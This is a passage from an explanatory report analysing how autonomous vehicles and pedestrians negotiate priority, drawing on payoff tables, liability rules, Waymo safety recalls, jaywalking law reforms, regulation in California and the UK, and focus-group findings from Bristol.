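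American regulators have responded to particular failures, not to assertiveness in general. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo passed a school bus's extended stop arm, and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. It opened another after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before the impact, and the school district said the child's injuries were minor. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, partly because some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Those vehicles were too assertive in effect, whatever the cause.

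Waymo's overall injury record shows no sign that assertive driving has made its cars more dangerous. In December 2025, the company was reporting 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and by the end of June 2026 the figure was 95%. The rise could be due to other software improvements, a changing mix of cities, or chance, since serious crashes are rare. Assertive driving could also have increased the risk in some situations even as the overall record improved.

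Waymo sets the driving style of its whole fleet, but Brooks predicted in 2017 that owners of driverless cars might be able to choose how much their cars inconvenience others. Pedestrians would then find it harder to learn from experience, because two cars that look identical might behave differently at the same crossing.

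## What can traffic law, liability and street design change?

Governments and street designers can alter the game without changing vehicles' software. For example, they can fine pedestrians for stepping into the road or put up a fence to prevent it. Millard-Ball's three scenarios for cities differ mainly in whether the authorities intervene and whom they favor.

### Three futures for city centres

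Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes all three scenarios. In the first, pedestrians take over. People walk in the centre because cars can hardly move there, and AVs drop their passengers at the edge. In Millard-Ball's sketch of 2050, children play basketball on residential streets. The payoff table is unchanged in this scenario, so the AV always yields and the pedestrian always goes.

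This assumes that nearly every vehicle is automated, or that people can tell which ones are. In the earlier calculation, pedestrians who can't tell the difference keep waiting until AVs make up about 99% of traffic. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a cyclist meets a random mix of AVs and human-driven vehicles at a crossing. The cyclist yields in equilibrium even when about 82% of the vehicles are AVs.

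In the second scenario, the authorities keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement and fining people who cross illegally. A fence removes the pedestrian's option to go, which is the top row of the payoff table. A fine leaves that option open but lowers the pedestrian's payoff for taking it, whether or not the vehicle yields. Pedestrians who break the law would also bear most of the liability for collisions, which changes the payoffs only if both sides go.

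In the third, people keep driving themselves because pedestrians still give way to human drivers. This assumes that the delay in an AV outweighs the benefit of not driving, and the delay would have to be very long. If an hour as a passenger is half as tiresome as an hour at the wheel, a person would rather drive only if a 20-minute trip took more than 40 minutes in an AV. To add those 20 minutes, the AV would have to lose 4 seconds to pedestrians 300 times, or wait 142 seconds at each of eight or nine of the very busy crossings described earlier.

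None of the three scenarios has happened. Observers have seen little of the boldness that the first depends on, and the law on crossing the street has moved away from the second. Waymo has responded to the threat of delay by making its cars more assertive, which none of the scenarios includes.

### Fines for crossing

*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an essay in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, lists places that have stopped treating jaywalking as a crime or eased the rules against it: Virginia in 2020, Denver and California in 2023, and New York City in 2024. The main aim was to take away a power that police were abusing, and AVs had little to do with these changes.

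In California, crossing outside a crosswalk can still be a violation, but since January 2023 police may stop someone for it only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. New York City lets people cross anywhere, even against the signal, but doesn't give them the right of way when they do. Both reforms remove the expected fine from the pedestrian's payoff for crossing without giving the pedestrian priority. As AVs stop more reliably, stepping out in front of one becomes less dangerous, so California's test could make it harder for police to justify stopping a pedestrian who does so.

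In theory, even a rare fine would deter people. Suppose an AV does not give up its turn to pedestrians waiting at the kerb but brakes for anyone who steps out. A pedestrian saves 4 seconds by stepping out, or about 10 on a street like those in Minnesota. To someone who values their time at $20 an hour, 10 seconds is worth less than 6 cents, so a $200 fine outweighs the time saved if police catch more than one offender in 3,600. But people may well ignore a chance that small.

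AVs could make detection nearly certain, since their cameras record everyone who walks in front of them. Changing Lanes predicts that no Western city would dare to use them for enforcement, and that robotaxi companies wouldn't ask for it because they depend on public tolerance. It recommends shame instead, with a loud alarm or a remote operator's voice telling the person to step away from the vehicle. Like a fine, shame would lower the pedestrian's payoff from stepping out, and it would have to outweigh only the few seconds saved. The essay compares it to the disapproval that helped to end smoking in restaurants. That comparison is weakest in places like New York, where crossing against the light is common and legal, so few bystanders would disapprove.

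### Who pays for a collision?

Liability rules change only the payoffs for a crash. Suppose the pedestrian and the AV's operator would each lose 100 seconds in a collision before compensation, and compensation can cover half of the pedestrian's loss. The last two columns show how likely the other side must be to go before each would switch to yielding.

| Rule | Pedestrian's loss | Operator's loss | Pedestrian goes if the chance is below | Vehicle goes if the chance is below |
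|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays compensation | 100 | 100 | 1/49 | 1/49 |
| Operator pays for every collision | 50 | 150 | 1/24 | 1/74 |
| Operator doesn't pay when the pedestrian is at fault | 100 | 100 | 1/49 | 1/49 |
| Operator pays the full loss to the state | 100 | 200 | 1/49 | 1/99 |

If the operator pays for every collision, the AV needs more certainty before it goes and the pedestrian needs less, so the AV yields more and pedestrians take less care. The economist Jennifer Reinganum found something similar for harmful products. Customers become careless if the firm pays whatever happens, and letting the firm pay less when the customer was negligent corrects this. The third rule does the same at a crossing. It makes pedestrians bear their full loss when they step out without priority, but still protects those who cross lawfully.

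Making the operator pay regardless of fault also gives it a reason to limit how much its cars drive. As the legal economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, drivers who pay only when they are at fault can avoid paying by driving carefully, however many miles they cover. For a robotaxi company, those miles include the ones its cars travel empty. The payoff table leaves out this effect because it starts from an encounter between a car and a pedestrian.

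The last row adapts a proposal from Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* for a future in which all cars are automated. Damages would go to the state instead of the victim, so that each side faces the whole loss. In Shavell's model, making manufacturers pay victims would leave the risk of accidents about the same as it would be without liability. But paying the state would be hard on injured pedestrians, who would need their own insurance.

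Liability probably does little to stop people exploiting a very reliable AV. In the earlier example, compensation for half the loss would raise the failure rate a pedestrian tolerates from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50,000. The AV failed only once in a million, so the pedestrian steps out with or without compensation. Operators are much more likely to respond to liability, because a fleet that meets thousands of people a day will eventually have collisions to pay for.

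### A game with a lawmaker in it

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) models how a liability rule would affect everyone's care when AVs share the road with human drivers, but it leaves out pedestrians. The lawmaker moves first, setting how much care the law expects from each kind of vehicle. A single manufacturer then decides how good its AVs' sensors will be, weighing their cost against its share of crash losses. Human drivers, who can recognise AVs, move last and choose one level of care around AVs and another around each other.

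After a crash between an AV and a human driver, the manufacturer pays this share of the loss:

(*σ*<sub>A</sub>/*c*<sub>A</sub>) / (*σ*<sub>A</sub>/*c*<sub>A</sub> + *σ*<sub>H</sub>/*c*<sub>H</sub>)

Here *c* is the care each side took and *σ* is the standard of care the law sets for that side. If the standards are equal and the AV took twice as much care as the driver, the manufacturer pays a third. If the lawmaker then doubles the AV's standard, the manufacturer pays half.

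With equal standards, the manufacturer made its AVs more careful as their share of traffic grew, up to about 70%. Human drivers responded by taking less care around AVs, and always took less care around them than around each other. Crashes still became rarer overall because the AVs' extra care more than made up for this.

In the model by Di and colleagues, the lawmaker did best by being stricter with human drivers while they were the majority and with AVs after that. Di and colleagues conclude that well-designed liability helps to prevent drivers from becoming careless. But in their results, once AVs made up more than half of traffic, drivers took even less care under the best rule than under equal standards. This is because the lawmaker minimises total cost, which includes the effort of driving carefully, and AVs can provide care at lower cost than people can.

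The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes. Di and colleagues chose cost functions that guarantee a single equilibrium. In their comparison with real data, they give 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents as a rate of 0.08, but the correct rate is 0.008. The human rate is therefore about three times the 0.0027 they calculate for Waymo, not thirty times. Even that comparison is unreliable, because the Waymo figure divides crashes by the number of times a human had to intervene.

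*Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2024) presents a later model that adds buyers, who choose between an AV and an ordinary car. A safer AV avoids some crashes that human drivers would have caused, so it also protects people who didn't buy one, and the manufacturer can't charge them for that benefit. This matters for Millard-Ball's third scenario, because safer AVs also make it a little safer to keep driving yourself.

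### Who answers for a traffic violation?

In the payoff table, the driver loses nothing by going while the pedestrian waits. A fine for failing to yield adds a loss to that outcome. A driver who yields to a pedestrian who is sure to wait loses 2 seconds, so the expected fine has to outweigh that delay to make yielding the better choice. Police also need someone to fine. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, there was no driver to ticket. *We Must Price and Manage The Curb Before Robo-Taxis and Other AVs* (2026), a contributed article in Streetsblog USA, says that AVs in Los Angeles occupy metered spaces without paying and can't get tickets there.

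California passed a law in 2024 to close part of this gap. From July 2026, it lets police send the manufacturer a notice when one of its driverless cars appears to break a traffic law. The notice carries no fine, but the manufacturer has to report it to the state's motor vehicle department, which controls the company's permit. The threat of losing that permit could matter far more to a company than a ticket, though it is only loosely tied to how a car behaves at any one crosswalk.

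The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further, though the government did not plan to have the whole scheme in force until 2027. The company that gets a self-driving vehicle authorised is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for that driving. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. Under a 2018 Act, the vehicle's insurer pays an injured victim, minus a share if the victim was partly to blame, so a pedestrian who steps out carelessly still bears some of the loss.

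Rules about who pays can also change what counts as fault. Goudkamp notes in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that after legislation made insurance compulsory, courts raised the standard of care for drivers, though they still nominally required only reasonable driving. Courts could also raise the standard for robotaxi companies, which can afford to pay.

In the United States, the federal government traditionally sets vehicle safety standards, states license drivers and local governments regulate road use, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). A robotaxi's software is both vehicle and driver, so this division doesn't make clear who should regulate it. Vital City, a New York policy journal, reports that a House committee has advanced a bill that would override much state regulation of AVs. Cities are also short of staff. Officials usually have to leave other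 projects to work on robotaxis, according to *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from NACTO, an association of city transport departments.

The International Association of Transportation Regulators has proposed a simpler principle, "Operators Always Pay". Changing Lanes' *‘As Good as Ridehail’ Isn’t Good Enough (But It's Close)* endorses it because it protects the public and lets companies know what to expect. But payment after a collision doesn't cover violations that hurt nobody. In Austin, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a recall. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* counts at least 25 violations there in the 2025–26 school year, one as late as March.

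Federal rules may eventually cover how AVs behave on the street. In July 2026, NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for AVs. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, wants companies to publish a plain-language "safety contract" that explains how their cars behave around pedestrians, cyclists, school buses and emergency crews. Everyone could then look up the convention instead of guessing, but anyone who wanted to exploit the cars could use the contract to learn how.

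### Settling priority in the street itself

A traffic light leaves the payoff table unchanged. People obey it because they expect the other side to go on green, which makes it a correlated equilibrium. An AV that brakes for anyone in the road gives pedestrians less reason to obey. A pedestrian facing a red light loses 4 seconds by waiting and nothing by walking, so only habit, a fine or the human drivers in the other lane keep them on the kerb. If every pedestrian ignored the light, it would have no effect and the AV would lose 4 seconds each time.

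A traffic light can cut AV delays even if some pedestrians ignore it. If nine people in ten obeyed the light at the very busy crossing, an AV with a green would wait only about 1.5 seconds for a gap, instead of 142.

At a marked crossing, the rule is that the driver yields and the pedestrian goes, which is one of the game's equilibria, and the driver is at fault if there is a crash. Many human drivers fail to yield at marked crossings, as in Milwaukee, but a company can program its AVs to comply. Marked crossings can also save AVs time by bringing pedestrians to the same place. An AV loses about 16 seconds if it stops for four people at different points along a block, but about 4 seconds if they cross together.

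Low speed limits reduce both the losses from a crash and the vehicle's loss from yielding. A car that brakes to a stop and pulls away at a comfortable 2.5 metres per second squared loses about 5.4 seconds from 30 miles an hour and 3.3 seconds from 30 km/h. But the slower car takes an extra 4.5 seconds to cover every 100 metres, so the lower limit saves time only if the car has to stop more than twice in that distance. Safety is the better argument for the lower limit, because slower vehicles stop sooner and do less harm, even if pedestrians step out in front of them more often.

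Separating pedestrians from vehicles removes the game of chicken from most of the street. Parkin, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding interactions between autonomous vehicles and other road users*, place a fully segregated AV network at one extreme and shared space, where nobody has defined priority, at the other. Fences force long detours on people on foot. If crossings are 200 metres apart and someone's destination is directly across the road, the average detour is 100 metres, or about 71 seconds at 1.4 metres per second. Each detour would have to spare about 18 vehicles a 4-second delay before the fence saved time overall.

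Giving AVs their own lanes separates them from human drivers but doesn't always reduce crashes. In the model by Di and colleagues, separate lanes raised the total crash rate when AVs made up less than about 60% of traffic, because a manufacturer bought cheaper sensors for cars that met only each other. The total social cost still fell. Changing Lanes suggests a compromise in which AVs get fast roads around each neighbourhood and drive very slowly on the streets inside it, but acknowledges that building this in existing cities would be expensive and take years, perhaps decades.

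### What people in Bristol expected

For *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (2021), Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst asked 65 people in eight focus groups in and around Bristol, England, how AVs should behave. The groups looked at pictures from the Highway Code, Britain's guide to the rules of the road. They expected AVs to follow the Code better than people do, by keeping to speed limits and giving cyclists enough room, and some cyclists wanted every lorry and white van to become driverless.

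In every discussion of pedestrians, the same participants raised the possibility that people might wander into the road and stop traffic, and one pointed out that protesters could block a street this way. A driver expected to become aggressive and pull out in front of AVs, because "he'll stop and there is no one to yell at me". Others thought that an AV's cameras would discourage serious rule-breaking. Several predicted Millard-Ball's second scenario, with jaywalking fines "like in the States" and fixed places to cross.

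These are guesses by people who had mostly never encountered an AV, and the groups were better educated than the general public. They do show that people's wishes can conflict. People want AVs to obey the rules to the letter, but an AV that does so will yield where human drivers don't. Since January 2022, the Highway Code has said that drivers should give way to people waiting to cross a road that the driver is turning into. Ignoring a "should" rule isn't an offence in itself, so many drivers can carry on as before. If AVs always follow this rule, pedestrians will have one more reason to treat them differently from human-driven cars.

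### Whose delay counts?

When a pedestrian stops waiting for AVs, the total delay is still 4 seconds, but it falls on the vehicle instead of the pedestrian. Someone measuring traffic flow would see this as exploitation, while someone measuring how easily people can walk would see pedestrians getting back time they used to lose.

Changing Lanes argues that the people delayed include a nurse on the way to a shift, an old person who can no longer drive, and anyone on a bus or waiting for an ambulance. Its best argument appeals to pedestrians' own interests. If pedestrians, to save a few seconds each, make robotaxis too slow to be worth taking, human drivers will stay on the road for longer, and they injure far more pedestrians than Waymo's cars do. The strength of this argument depends on whether the delays would put passengers off, which seems likely only in dense crowds.

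The best reply on behalf of pedestrians is that the old arrangement was never fair. Calling it exploitation when people take priority they wouldn't take from a human driver assumes that the human driver's share was fair. But pedestrians in Milwaukee gave way to drivers who had a legal duty to stop, because a mistake could kill them. On this view, a person who stops giving way once the danger has gone takes nothing that belonged to the driver. Streetsblog SF's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) takes the same side in saying that cities should plan for a world in which no car, automated or not, kills anyone.

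Counting the people delayed rather than the vehicles settles who should yield in some cases, but not always in pedestrians' favour. A bus with 30 passengers that stops for one pedestrian delays its passengers by a combined 120 seconds to save the pedestrian 4. At the very busy crossing, a short pause by five pedestrians saves a single passenger more than two minutes. This measure gives no reason to put an empty AV ahead of pedestrians, because it has nobody inside to delay. Millard-Ball imagines 70,000 empty AVs creeping round the block after the Super Bowl so that each can reach the kerb just as its owner walks out.
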